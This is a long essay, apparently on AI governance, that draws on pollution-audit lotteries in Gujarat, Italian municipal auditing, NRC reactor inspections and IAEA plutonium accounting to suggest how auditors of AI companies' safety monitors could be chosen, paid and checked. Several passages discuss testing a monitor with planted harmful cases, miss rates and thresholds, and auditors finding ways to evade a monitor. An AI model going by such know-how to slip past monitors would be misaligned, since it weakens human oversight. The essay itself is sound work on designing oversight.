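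The evidence on the separate parts of the new system is weaker. Paying for accuracy probably helped, because the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But the researchers had also just held a new lottery and shown auditors how their earlier readings scored, so the bonus may not explain the whole increase.

Back-checks may work even when plants choose their auditors. After the colleges began visiting plants under this older system, audit firms with a recently checked client reported more accurately at those plants. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

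Higher pay alone probably did little. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per plant than under the old system, but doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 more. If nobody was checking, an auditor who cared only about money would still have invented the readings.

### Extra inspections did much less

J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes a related experiment in which the same four economists paid for more visits by the board's own inspectors. Of 960 plants, 481 received one guaranteed extra visit a year and a 66% chance of another in each of the three remaining quarters, or about three a year. The economists assigned these visits at random, so the board couldn't direct them at plants it suspected.

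*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that inspections more than doubled but compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the board planned. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The researchers estimate, using a model fitted to the experiment, that an inspection the board targeted cut pollution three times as much as a random one.

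This is consistent with the audit experiment, because the two lotteries served different purposes. Assigning auditors at random prevents a plant from hiring a lenient one. Selecting plants at random wastes visits on clean plants, though a regulator still needs some random checks to find violations it doesn't suspect. An AI audit body could likewise assign auditors at random and let them concentrate on the riskiest traffic.

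### The state kept the lottery and dropped the back-checks

The board approved the reform in 2012, but the High Court also had to agree, and the new rules took effect only in January 2015. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, auditors would be randomly assigned and their work "double-checked for accuracy". Software now assigned the auditors, and plants paid a fixed price. The board was still assigning auditors "through randomization" in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

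The back-checks, the one part of the reform that could catch false reporting, had not started by 2019. 3ie found that officials were reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". Software could run the parts it adopted. 3ie suspects that a shortage of staff or money, or pressure from existing auditors, explains why the back-checks had not begun.

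A later review by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), suggests that this mattered. The CAG examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019, mostly on large plants such as power stations and refineries. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, found that the auditors' air readings did not match those from the board's inspections or from automatic monitors in the chimneys. Only six reports estimated a plant's total emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong. The board had not challenged the auditors about the missing estimates. In 2018 the state also abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts.

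The CAG concluded that the scheme's purpose was "defeated", partly because the public could not see the reports. It did not report the size or direction of the mismatches, so they may reflect carelessness more than favouritism. Either way, they show that random assignment did not guarantee good audits once nobody repeated the measurements.

Two other Indian states considered the reform but did not adopt it. National rules issued in 2025 provide for random assignment, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for giving the public too little access to the findings.

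### Italian towns tested the lottery by itself

Italy provides a test of random assignment without the other changes. Mayors used to choose the accountants who audited their towns' budgets. From December 2012, a computer drew the auditor at random from a public list whenever a three-year term ended. The rules on pay stayed the same. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns where the auditor's term ended early with those where it ended later. The share of auditors who served a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Towns' budget surpluses rose by 8%, mostly because they collected more property tax.

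Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020) studied the same reform in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest* and found that reported surpluses fell by €34 to €42 per person. They take this as a sign of more honest accounts, because the digits in central and southern towns' accounts also began to look less like invented numbers.

The two studies define the surplus differently and use different comparisons. Most of the fall that Barone and colleagues found comes from comparing reformed towns with towns in five self-governing regions. Vannutelli excludes those regions because they set their own budget rules, which seems safer. The fall also shrinks to between €9 and €15 without the most extreme values.

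The disagreement shows why back-checks are valuable to researchers as well as regulators. A stricter auditor can raise a town's reported surplus by improving its finances, but can also lower it by exposing losses that an earlier auditor hid. In Gujarat, reported pollution rose while actual pollution fell, so without the colleges' readings the reform might have looked like a failure.

The Italian lottery also had political enemies. In December 2019, large cities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

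### Few auditors and no chimney

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use. Italy had over 150,000 registered accountants. If only four organisations could audit an AI company, each would have a one-in-four chance of drawing the same client again the next year, and conflicts of interest might rule out one or two. A lottery would still help, because a lenient auditor would be no more likely to get the job than a strict one.

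Assigning auditors at random each year suited Gujarat, where an audit took about three days, but at an AI company it would waste what auditors had learned about the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn about each client. AI auditors could therefore be chosen by lottery for a single, non-renewable term, which evidence from company audits in Italy seems to support. Vannutelli found larger improvements where the randomly assigned auditor had more expertise, so the lottery should include only auditors who can do the work.

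Central payment is easier to copy, and one proposal for funding AI assessments already includes a common fund. But Gujarat could set one flat fee because the plants were similar. AI companies differ much more, so a flat fee would reward auditors for doing shallow work at the most complicated ones. Someone other than the company would have to estimate the cost of each audit.

Back-checks are the hardest part to transfer to AI monitors. Two teams can put the same instrument in the same chimney and expect similar readings, but a monitor's miss rate depends on which harmful cases the auditor plants, so two honest auditors could report 2% and 15%. A back-checker would have to rerun the first auditor's cases on a saved copy of the monitor, at the same trigger threshold, to test whether the auditor reported honestly. It would also have to write new cases to test whether the original ones were any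 good.

Paying auditors for accuracy could therefore do harm if it rewarded agreement with the back-checker on every finding. If an auditor found a subtle way to evade the monitor and the back-checker missed it, the auditor would look inaccurate and earn less. The bonus should depend only on results that a second team can reproduce, such as traffic counts and catch rates on a fixed set of cases.

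The researchers in Gujarat could also average thousands of readings from hundreds of plants, so chance differences between two visits mostly cancelled out. With six or eight AI companies, a regulator would have to investigate each disagreement individually, and the back-checker would need the same access to the company's systems as the first auditor to do this.

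## Inspectors and warning thresholds at American nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, stations its own inspectors inside each one, so the operator neither chooses nor hires them. It also sets performance thresholds in advance and inspects a plant more closely as its performance falls past each one.

### Inspectors with an office at the plant

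The NRC began placing "resident" inspectors at plants in 1978. Before that, inspectors travelled from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at plants, much of it reading records, according to GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, a 1983 review by Congress's auditors. NRC's *Benchmarking* counts 119 residents at 57 sites. A site with one or two reactors normally gets two residents, and a site with three reactors gets three.

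Federal rules require plants to give resident inspectors a free office and to let them in as readily as plant employees, subject to the usual security and radiation checks. Plant staff must not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar access for AI auditors, who currently have to negotiate for it.

Resident inspectors walk through the plant, observe the control room, watch tests and repairs, and read the operator's internal reports of faults. They are also usually the first inspectors to respond when something goes wrong. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual in force since July, they concentrate on the equipment that matters most to safety instead of drawing a random sample. Inspectors must also spend at least 50 hours a year at each site at night, on weekends or on holidays. This minimum is less than 1%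 of the year's roughly 5,600 night and weekend hours, but staff can't predict the visits, so any night shift could have its work checked.

The law requires the NRC to recover as much of its budget as practicable through fees, according to its inspector general's *Semiannual Report* (NRC OIG, 2025). The NRC also bills plants for inspectors' hours. A plant therefore pays for its inspectors but can't dismiss them or bargain over the fee. It does save money if the NRC inspects less, which gives the industry a reason to lobby for fewer inspections.

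### How long an inspector may stay

Congress worried early on that resident inspectors would lose their objectivity through daily contact with plant staff. The NRC has limited their time at one site for most of the programme's history, but has changed the limit repeatedly. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) gives the reasons for the earlier changes.

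| When | Longest stay at one site | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover and moving costs |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Fear of losing experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look at each plant |
| 1998 | 7 years | A budget saving that began as a trial |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts |

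The 1984 change followed GAO's review. Resident inspectors told GAO that they needed one to two years to get to know a plant, and some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in faults they had first thought were isolated. GAO also cited an estimate that each move would cost an inspector $7,700 on average. It recommended encouraging inspectors to move without forcing them, and using other safeguards such as a new supervisor every three years.

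GAO reported that the NRC had not found inspectors' objectivity to be a significant problem, but acknowledged that the NRC had limited ways of testing it. GAO had interviewed 21 resident inspectors but did not choose them at random. An inspector who has gradually adopted the plant's view of what matters is also unlikely to notice the change.

Callan's figures suggest that high turnover was a bigger problem than overfamiliarity in the 1990s. In November 1997, junior residents had spent an average of 1.4 years at their current site and senior residents 2.1 years. Their completed stays would be longer, but few residents can have been close to the five-year limit. In the 1997 fiscal year, 22% of residents left the programme, twice the share in 1994.

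Recruitment was also the reason for the latest change, which the commission approved in September 2025 (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) explained that the posts were hard to fill because inspectors had to move at least every seven years. The NRC's staff had also compared the programme with those of other agencies and found no agency that was worried about objectivity. At the Department of Energy, most site representatives stay at one facility for their whole career. This is weak evidence that long stays are safe, since an agency that doesn't test for lost objectivity won't find it. Studies of audit partners add little evidence, because few American partners stay with the same client for more than five years.

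The NRC has other rules to keep inspectors independent of the plants they inspect. The early ones, which GAO reprinted, banned gifts, shares in nuclear companies, and evenings out with plant staff even if the inspector paid, though an inspector could occasionally accept a TV dinner at the plant. Inspectors also couldn't seek a job with a plant while dealing with it on the NRC's behalf. The NRC suspended one regional inspector for 30 days without pay for taking free tickets from a utility employee.

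Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, issued in March 2025, resident inspectors spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. Managers assess each inspector's objectivity in writing every year, based partly on whether the inspector independently checks what the plant reports. Residents don't normally return to a former site, and any exception requires at least four years in other posts.

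### From a measurement to a colour

The Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC introduced in 2000, combines performance indicators from plants with inspectors' findings about faults or broken rules. Plants report the indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, following an industry guideline, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 99-02* (2013). Each indicator and each significant finding is rated green, white, yellow or red, from best to worst.

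For many indicators, the NRC set the threshold between green and white at the 95th percentile of past results from all operating plants, which left the worst 5% outside green. Crossing this threshold shows that a plant is doing unusually badly compared with others, but not how dangerous it is.

The yellow and red thresholds are based on estimated risk. Engineers model equipment failures and operator errors to estimate the yearly chance of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down or melt. Yellow begins where worse performance would add about 1 in 100,000 to that chance, and red begins where it would add about 1 in 10,000. For example, if each extra shutdown carried a 4-in-a-million chance of core damage, 25 extra shutdowns a year would add 1 in 10,000. For findings about reactor safety, the NRC also uses a risk-based white threshold, set at 1 in a million.

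To calculate the shutdown indicator, a plant divides its unplanned shutdowns over the past four quarters by the hours the reactor ran, then multiplies by 7,000, which is about 80% of the hours in a year. The NRC has published thresholds of 3, 6 and 25. The table applies them to a reactor that ran for 8,000 hours.

| Colour | Shutdowns per 7,000 hours | Actual shutdowns in 8,000 hours | NRC's response |
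|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 or fewer | 0 to 3 | Normal inspections |
| White | More than 3, up to 6 | 4 to 6 | An extra inspection of the causes and the plant's repairs |
| Yellow | More than 6, up to 25 | 7 to 28 | A larger inspection, including the NRC's own check of how far the problem extends |
| Red | More than 25 | 29 or more | A plant-wide inspection, after which the NRC may order changes or a shutdown |

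Several white results in the same area of safety can also trigger the response set for a yellow result. Because the NRC decides on these responses in advance, a plant has less room to argue that its case is special.

The red line for shutdowns has little practical use, because a reactor would have to shut down unexpectedly about every 12 days for a year to reach it. One commissioner objected in a vote published by the NRC (1999) that the staff themselves considered such a high value unachievable. Other indicators have no yellow or red line, because the NRC couldn't tie them directly to risk data. For example, unplanned changes in a reactor's power can never count as worse than white, however many there are.

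The NRC's independent safety advisers warned in 2000 that most indicators would always be green, according to the NRC's *Revised Reactor Oversight Process*. Some of them thought the white line was too lax to give early warning. The advisers also wanted indicators of safety culture and of how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems.

An AI regulator could set similar thresholds for a monitor's miss rate, but would have trouble calibrating them. The NRC had about 100 reactors to compare, whereas with six AI companies, a 95th percentile would be little more than the worst company's result. The higher thresholds would require a model of how missed alarms lead to harm, and nobody has a reliable one. Leaving some thresholds blank, as the NRC did, seems better than inventing a number, provided inspectors can still act on a serious problem the indicator doesn't measure.

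### A hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a pineapple-sized hole in its lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. The lining was designed to resist corrosion, not to hold that pressure by itself.

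The plant's indicators had all been green. None of them measured corrosion, and the leak was too small to turn the leakage indicator white. The reactor could run with few unplanned shutdowns while the acid ate into its lid. The NRC later estimated that the plant's faults had created about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over the year before the discovery, which was 60 times the threshold for a red finding. It issued a red finding in 2003, more than a year after the workers found the hole.

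Plant staff had seen signs of the leak for years. Boric acid and rust clogged the filters on radiation monitors so quickly that staff sometimes had to change them every day or two, and crews repeatedly cleaned acid deposits off the air coolers. During refuelling in 2000, staff photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The NRC's inspector general later found that NRC inspectors had received reports of the deposits but didn't recognise how serious they were.

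The NRC's own task force concluded in September 2002 that the agency, the plant and the industry had failed to follow up similar leaks elsewhere. It also found that the NRC had not put together the information it already had about Davis-Besse. Resident inspectors could already enter the plant and read its reports, so more access would not have solved that problem. They needed someone to connect the clogged filters with the deposits on the reactor lid.

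The inspector general separately examined why the plant was still running in early 2002. After dangerous cracks turned up in another plant's nozzles, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant's refuelling in March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor by 31 December, but the agency let it run until 16 February.

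In December 2002 the inspector general concluded that a desire to limit FirstEnergy's financial losses had largely driven that decision, and criticised the NRC for in effect demanding absolute proof of danger before shutting a plant. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism. The hole had taken years to form, so the extra weeks probably added little to the damage, and the staff did not know about it. But they did know that the nozzles might be cracked, and they let FirstEnergy delay an expensive shutdown and keep running the reactor with that risk.

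FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about its past inspections of the lid. In 2006 its nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency.

The NRC's *Resident Inspector Demographics* explains that, after the incident, the agency followed a task force recommendation to track resident staffing more closely. But inspectors are still not allowed to track or analyse trends in minor faults. The plant does this itself, and inspectors may include minor faults only in a twice-yearly review. The rule saves time and stops inspectors from building a case out of trivial faults, but it also limits their chance to spot a pattern of small faults. Residents had told GAO that spotting such patterns was a benefit of staying longer at a plant.

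### Why almost everything is green

*Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that the yearly average of findings above green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than it was from 2000 to 2014, and the yearly average of indicators above green has been 86% lower. King, the NRC's top staff official, attributes most of the decline to safer plants.

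Other records support part of that explanation. Unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as common as in the first five years of the system. Events that could have led to core damage have fallen by about 60% since 2000. Plants would find both harder to hide than a fault that only an inspector might notice.

A fixed threshold makes this improvement look larger than it is. Suppose reactors average one unplanned shutdown a year, and the shutdowns happen independently. About 1.9% of reactors would have four or more in a year, enough to turn the indicator white. If the average halved, about 0.18% would, a fall of roughly 90%. The 86% fall in non-green indicators is therefore consistent with plants having about half as many problems as before.

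The same calculation shows how a threshold can go out of date when the average falls. If plants average one shutdown a year, the 95th percentile is three, which is the NRC's actual threshold, but if they average half that, it is two. Lowering the threshold would restore some early warning, but plants could then be rated white without getting any worse. A regulator could avoid penalising them by using the new threshold only to decide where to look first.

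Changes in how the NRC counts findings also matter. King acknowledges that the agency re-evaluated some security thresholds. Plant modifications have also made equipment failures less risky, so the same broken pump might have been rated white in 2005 and green today because the plant now has a backup. The backup makes the plant safer if staff could start it in time, but the rating depends on the NRC's estimate of whether they could.

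Plants have good reason to dispute such estimates, because a white finding brings extra inspections at the plant's expense. Before the NRC finalizes a finding above green, the operator can present its own evidence and risk calculations, and it can appeal afterwards. The industry's lobby has also asked the NRC to close white findings as soon as inspectors finish their follow-up, but POWER, a trade magazine, reports that the staff did not adopt the proposal.

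Green findings are the clearest evidence that inspectors' standards can change. Findings about faults discovered when equipment fails have fallen by 25% to 50% over 20 years. Findings that depend on an inspector noticing something fell much more sharply between 2015 and 2020, then rose again. Plants are unlikely to have improved and worsened that quickly. In 2015 the NRC trained inspectors to distinguish minor from reportable faults more consistently, because its regional offices reported very different numbers of findings. The pandemic then reduced inspections in 2020.

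An AI auditor could make a similar comparison. If a company's monitor raised far fewer alarms while outsiders reported as many incidents as before, the auditor should suspect the monitor or its threshold before concluding that the company's models have become safer.

The NRC also uses colours to assess its own work. Aird (2026) reports in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* that 12 of the agency's 17 measures for 2025 were green, two were yellow and three were red. One red measure tracks whether resident inspectors get experience at other sites to protect their objectivity, and another tracks whether the NRC completed its normal inspections. Aird blames a government shutdown late in the year and expects both to recover. That may be right, but the commission had also suspended its annual self-assessment report for 2024 and 2025, so the results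 got less attention than usual.

### Inspecting less from 2026

A 2024 law required the NRC to make its inspections more efficient, and an executive order from President Trump in May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. From July 2025, inspectors aimed for the minimum number of checks in each procedure instead of the average. In February 2026 the staff proposed further changes that would bring the total cut in inspection hours to 38%. Inspections at a typical two-reactor site would fall from about 2,000 hours a year to about 1,250.

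The commission approved significant revisions in the spring. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that they include cutting the radiation-protection procedures from seven to four and designing one of the four for inspectors to carry out remotely.

The staff also proposed dropping the separate procedure for verifying the indicators that plants report and moving its most important checks into other inspections. They argued that the procedure had found few errors, and very few that changed how the NRC treated a plant. But plants knew that inspectors would check their figures, so the low error rate doesn't show that they would be as careful without the procedure. In Gujarat, auditors reported more accurately when they expected someone to repeat their measurements. Keeping a small number of random checks would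 cost little.

Another proposal would reduce the hours spent looking for boric acid corrosion, the cause of the hole at Davis-Besse. A reasonable argument for this is that many plants have since replaced their reactor lids with ones that use a more crack-resistant alloy. Still, Davis-Besse also looked like a good performer before workers found the hole.

The staff would also abolish the team inspection held every two years to check how a plant handles its own problems. Over ten years, inspections under the wider procedure for this work produced 972 findings. Twelve were white, and none of those came from the team visits, which is good evidence that the visits weren't the best way to find serious faults. Resident inspectors would take over the work, checking smaller samples each year.

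A staff member formally objected to a separate proposal to change which faults are too minor to report. Plants would still have to correct the faults, but fewer might appear in public reports. The NRC has not published the objection, so outsiders can't judge it.

The NRC is keeping two resident inspectors at each plant while making regional inspections smaller and less frequent. Residents will spend some of the time they save on work that regional specialists used to do. Each resident may now stay for ten years, so plants will see fewer inspectors who are new to them. The NRC could make up for this by sending residents to other plants for more than a week a year, which would cost less than moving their families.

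The industry wants to go further. *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), by its lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, recommended abolishing the regional offices and "streamlining" the office of the inspector general, which had criticised the NRC's decision on Davis-Besse. The NRC is also exposed to pressure from the White House. Trump dismissed Hanson in June 2025, the day after Hanson signed his vote on the ten-year limit. Hanson said the president had given no cause, and nothing suggests the vote was the reason.

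## International inspection for missing nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous body within the United Nations system, checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. A country can turn away IAEA inspectors, but an American nuclear plant has to admit inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). IAEA statisticians can calculate, before an inspection begins, how much plutonium someone could take without setting off an alarm, whereas few auditors in any field know how much their own methods could miss.

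### Checking a country's books

Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed to put all its nuclear material under the IAEA's checks, known as safeguards. Safeguards are meant to provide "timely detection" if a country diverts a significant quantity of material, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection*. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use to make weapons or for unknown purposes. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets the significant quantity at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A country might be able to make one bomb from either amount, allowing for waste in manufacturing.

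The checks begin with each plant's own measurements of what arrives, what leaves and what it has in stock. The government reports the totals to the agency. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, count the containers, and weigh or test some of them with their own instruments. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens around it.

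The glossary gives a formula for the number of containers to test: n = N(1 − β^(1/D)). N is the total number of containers, D is how many a thief would have to empty to get a significant quantity, and β is the acceptable chance of picking none of the emptied ones. Suppose a store has 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so a thief needs to empty four. Inspectors must test 438 cans for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, or 160 for a 50% chance.

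The thief could instead take a few grams from every can. Inspectors would then be sure to pick a tampered can but might not notice anything wrong with it, so they test many cans quickly and a few very precisely.

These measurements can expose an operator that falsifies its records. An operator could instead record the stock truthfully and let the loss pass for measurement error. Only a statistical test on the plant's whole material balance might detect this.

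### Who the inspectors are and who pays them

The inspectors are IAEA employees. The agency proposes named inspectors to each country, which can object to any of them, either at once or years later. If a country refuses so many that inspections suffer, the director general can take the matter to the agency's board. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the director general, said this removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country.

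A country may have an honest reason to object to an inspector, such as suspecting them of being a spy. But the right to refuse individuals also lets it remove the people who know its programme best, in effect forcing a rotation whenever it likes. The agency also limits tenure itself, normally employing professional staff for no more than seven years, with exceptions.

Member states fund the agency through compulsory contributions that depend largely on national wealth, and some give extra money voluntarily. No country can reduce its own inspections by withholding a fee. But a very large contributor, such as the United States, which pays the most, could weaken the whole agency by not paying.

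The board has 35 member countries and meets about every three months. It appoints the director general, subject to approval by the full membership, and decides whether a country has broken its agreement. Some of its members are under inspection, and they vote as governments with allies and trade interests. The inspectors' technical findings therefore go to a political body before anything happens to the country.

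### How large a loss sets off the alarm

The largest measurement problem is at reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel in acid and separate the plutonium. The plutonium moves through tanks and pipes as a liquid, so nobody can simply count it. At the end of each period, often a year, the plant calculates its "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

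If every measurement were perfect and nobody took anything, material unaccounted for (MUF) would be zero. In practice it is a little above or below zero because scales, samples and laboratory tests all have errors. Sigma (σ) is the standard deviation of the combined error. If errors follow a bell curve and nothing has been taken, MUF falls within one σ of zero about two-thirds of the time.

The agency needs to decide how much material unaccounted for (MUF) should trigger an alarm. Suppose it accepts a 5% false-positive rate, so that 5% of balances with no missing material trigger one. On a bell curve, 5% of results are more than 1.645 standard deviations (σ) above the average, so the threshold is 1.645σ.

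Now suppose someone takes an amount L. The errors are unchanged, but the average MUF is now L instead of zero. For a 95% chance of an alarm, only 5% of results may fall below the threshold, which means the new average has to be 1.645σ above it. The loss must therefore be:

L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ, or about 3.3σ

A smaller loss can still set off the alarm, but less reliably. A loss of exactly 1.645σ has a 50% chance.

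### Thirty bombs' worth of plutonium

According to the glossary, the expected error in a plutonium reprocessing plant's material balance is about 1%. A large plant might separate 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year, roughly what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to handle. One per cent of that is 75 kg. The smallest loss the yearly balance can reliably detect is about 3.3 times as large, or about 247 kg, which is 31 significant quantities.

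If someone took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to only 6.2%. To detect 8 kg reliably, the plant would have to reduce its measurement error from 1% to about 0.03%.

The accounts are even less sensitive at the agency's present setting. The glossary gives a typical false-alarm rate of 1%, which raises the threshold to 2.33σ and increases the smallest loss the accounts can detect.

| False-alarm rate | Chance of detection | Loss needed | At the 7.5-tonne plant |
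|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 3.29σ | 247 kg |
| 1% | 95% | 3.97σ | 298 kg |
| 1% | 90% | 3.61σ | 271 kg |
| 1% | 50% | 2.33σ | 174 kg |

The agency has good reason to avoid false alarms, since each could lead it to suspect an innocent country of stealing plutonium. But with the false-alarm rate set at 1%, a balance test on this plant would miss an 8 kg theft almost 99% of the time.

Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the problem widely known in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group that campaigned against plutonium fuel. He estimated that a large plant would have to lose roughly 250 kg before the loss could be detected, and he doubted that the agency could meet its own goal there. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* calls the paper "seminal".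 J. E. Lovett took the opposite view in "International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective" (1990), published in a newsletter of the American Physical Society.

Miller's arithmetic is hard to dispute. The disagreement is about how much the agency can learn from more frequent counts and from evidence other than the material balance.

### Counting more often

An alarm from a yearly balance could also come many months too late. The glossary estimates that a country could turn pure plutonium compounds into bomb components in one to three weeks.

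If the plant closed its balance every month, each balance would cover 625 kg, and a 1% error would be 6.25 kg. The smallest reliably detectable loss would fall to about 21 kg. With 50 weekly balances of 150 kg each, it would fall to about 5 kg, which is below the significant quantity.

Those figures leave out the plutonium already in the tanks and pipes, which doesn't shrink when the period gets shorter. If the plant holds 500 kg at every count and measures it with an independent 1% error each time, the smallest detectable weekly loss is about 24 kg instead of 5 kg.

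More material can also build up inside equipment than the operator expects. In the 1990s, about 70 kg of plutonium built up in the production line of a Japanese fuel factory. WISE International, a network of anti-nuclear campaigners, reported that a spokesman said the operator had "never expected so much". Officials replied that they knew where the plutonium was and that IAEA inspectors had verified it.

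Near-real-time accounting is meant to solve this problem. Instruments in the tanks estimate the stock every few days or weeks, so the operator doesn't have to stop the plant and empty everything for each count. This works well against a sudden theft, because a large amount disappears between two readings.

The monthly balance works less well against slow theft. Someone who took 8 kg over a year would remove only 0.67 kg a month, about a tenth of σ for the monthly balance. Inspectors could add up the monthly results, but how much this helps depends on the kind of error. If each month's error is independent, high and low readings partly cancel out, so the yearly total has a σ of about 22 kg and the detectable loss is about 71 kg. If an instrument has the same 1% bias every month, nothing cancels out and the detectable loss is 247 kg again. The glossary notes that repeating a measurement reduces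 random error but not systematic error. For the same reason, rerunning seeded tests on an AI monitor every week can't make up for unrealistic test cases.

Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, a plant with no missing material has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in 12 monthly balances and a 92% chance in 50 weekly ones. At 1% per test, the weekly figure is still 39%. The agency can raise the threshold for each test to compensate, but then each test detects only larger losses.

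### Cameras, seals and wider access

A thief has to remove the plutonium from the building as well as hide the loss in the accounts. Cameras at the exits, radiation detectors and seals on storage vessels make removal harder, and none of them depends on weighing plutonium to within 1%. Inspectors also compare a plant's pipes with its declared design to check that nobody has added a hidden outlet.

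This is a strong reply to Miller. Adding cameras surely improves the odds of detection, but nobody can reliably say by how much. The 3.3σ calculation gives a definite detection rate for a loss of a given size, while the chance that a reviewer notices something odd on camera footage depends on the thief's ingenuity and the reviewer's attention.

All of these measures apply to places the country has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme partly alongside its declared facilities. In 1997 the agency adopted the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that requires countries to disclose more about their nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit more places. Inspectors can also swab surfaces for tiny particles that may reveal past work with uranium or plutonium.

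In a country that has accepted the protocol, the agency can look for signs of secret activity anywhere. If it finds no sign of secret activity or diversion, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It may then inspect some declared plants less. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center argues that this approach shouldn't come at the expense of better accounting at declared plants. That seems right for reprocessing plants, where the known stock is already large enough for many bombs. For a country with only one small research reactor, a secret site is probably the greater worry.

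The protocol is voluntary, so a country that wants to hide something can decline to sign it. Refusal attracts suspicion but doesn't prove that the country is hiding anything.

### The missing plutonium at Tokai

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the reprocessing plant at Tokai had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977 (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). The plant had extracted 6,890 kg, according to Dawn, and the shortfall was enough for about 25 bombs. The government denied that anyone had removed plutonium.

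The agency had been inspecting Tokai since 1977 but agreed with Japan only in 1996 to take random samples of the plant's liquid waste. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the sample results differed from the operator's figures. The agency told Japan about the discrepancy in 1998. Over the next few years, the agency, the government and the operator improved how the plant prepared and analysed its samples.

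By April 2003 the government had explained most of the gap, as The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) describes.

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| In liquid waste, some of it since turned into glass | 106 kg |
| Lost to radioactive decay in storage | 29 kg |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 kg |
| Still unaccounted for | 59 kg |
| Total | 206 kg |

The government blamed a computational error for the original figure. Nobody had weighed the plutonium before it arrived, so the expected total came from estimates of how much the reactors had made while burning uranium. Those estimates had errors too, which contributed to the difficulty.

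The remaining 59 kg is 0.8% of the plutonium that should have come through the plant. If the total was uncertain by 1%, the standard deviation was about 71 kg, so a gap of 59 kg is unremarkable. But with an error that large, the accounts also couldn't have ruled out the theft of enough plutonium for several bombs. The agency endorsed Japan's findings and said it was confident that nobody had diverted any material. That confidence had to come mostly from the cameras, seals and inspections, because the balance alone couldn't support it.

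Encouragingly, the agency's own sampling revealed that the operator had measured its waste badly for years. The delays are much less encouraging, since the agency took 19 years to get the sampling agreement and the public heard about the shortfall five years after Japan did.

Public figures remained hard to interpret afterwards. Japan published a 13 kg decrease from "internal processes" with its plutonium inventory for 2004, a category that combined transfers to waste with material unaccounted for. CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, reports in *Data* that the operator provided more detail only after a member of parliament asked. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2025) reported that the IAEA had again drawn the broader conclusion for Japan for 2024.

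### Iran shuts the inspectors out

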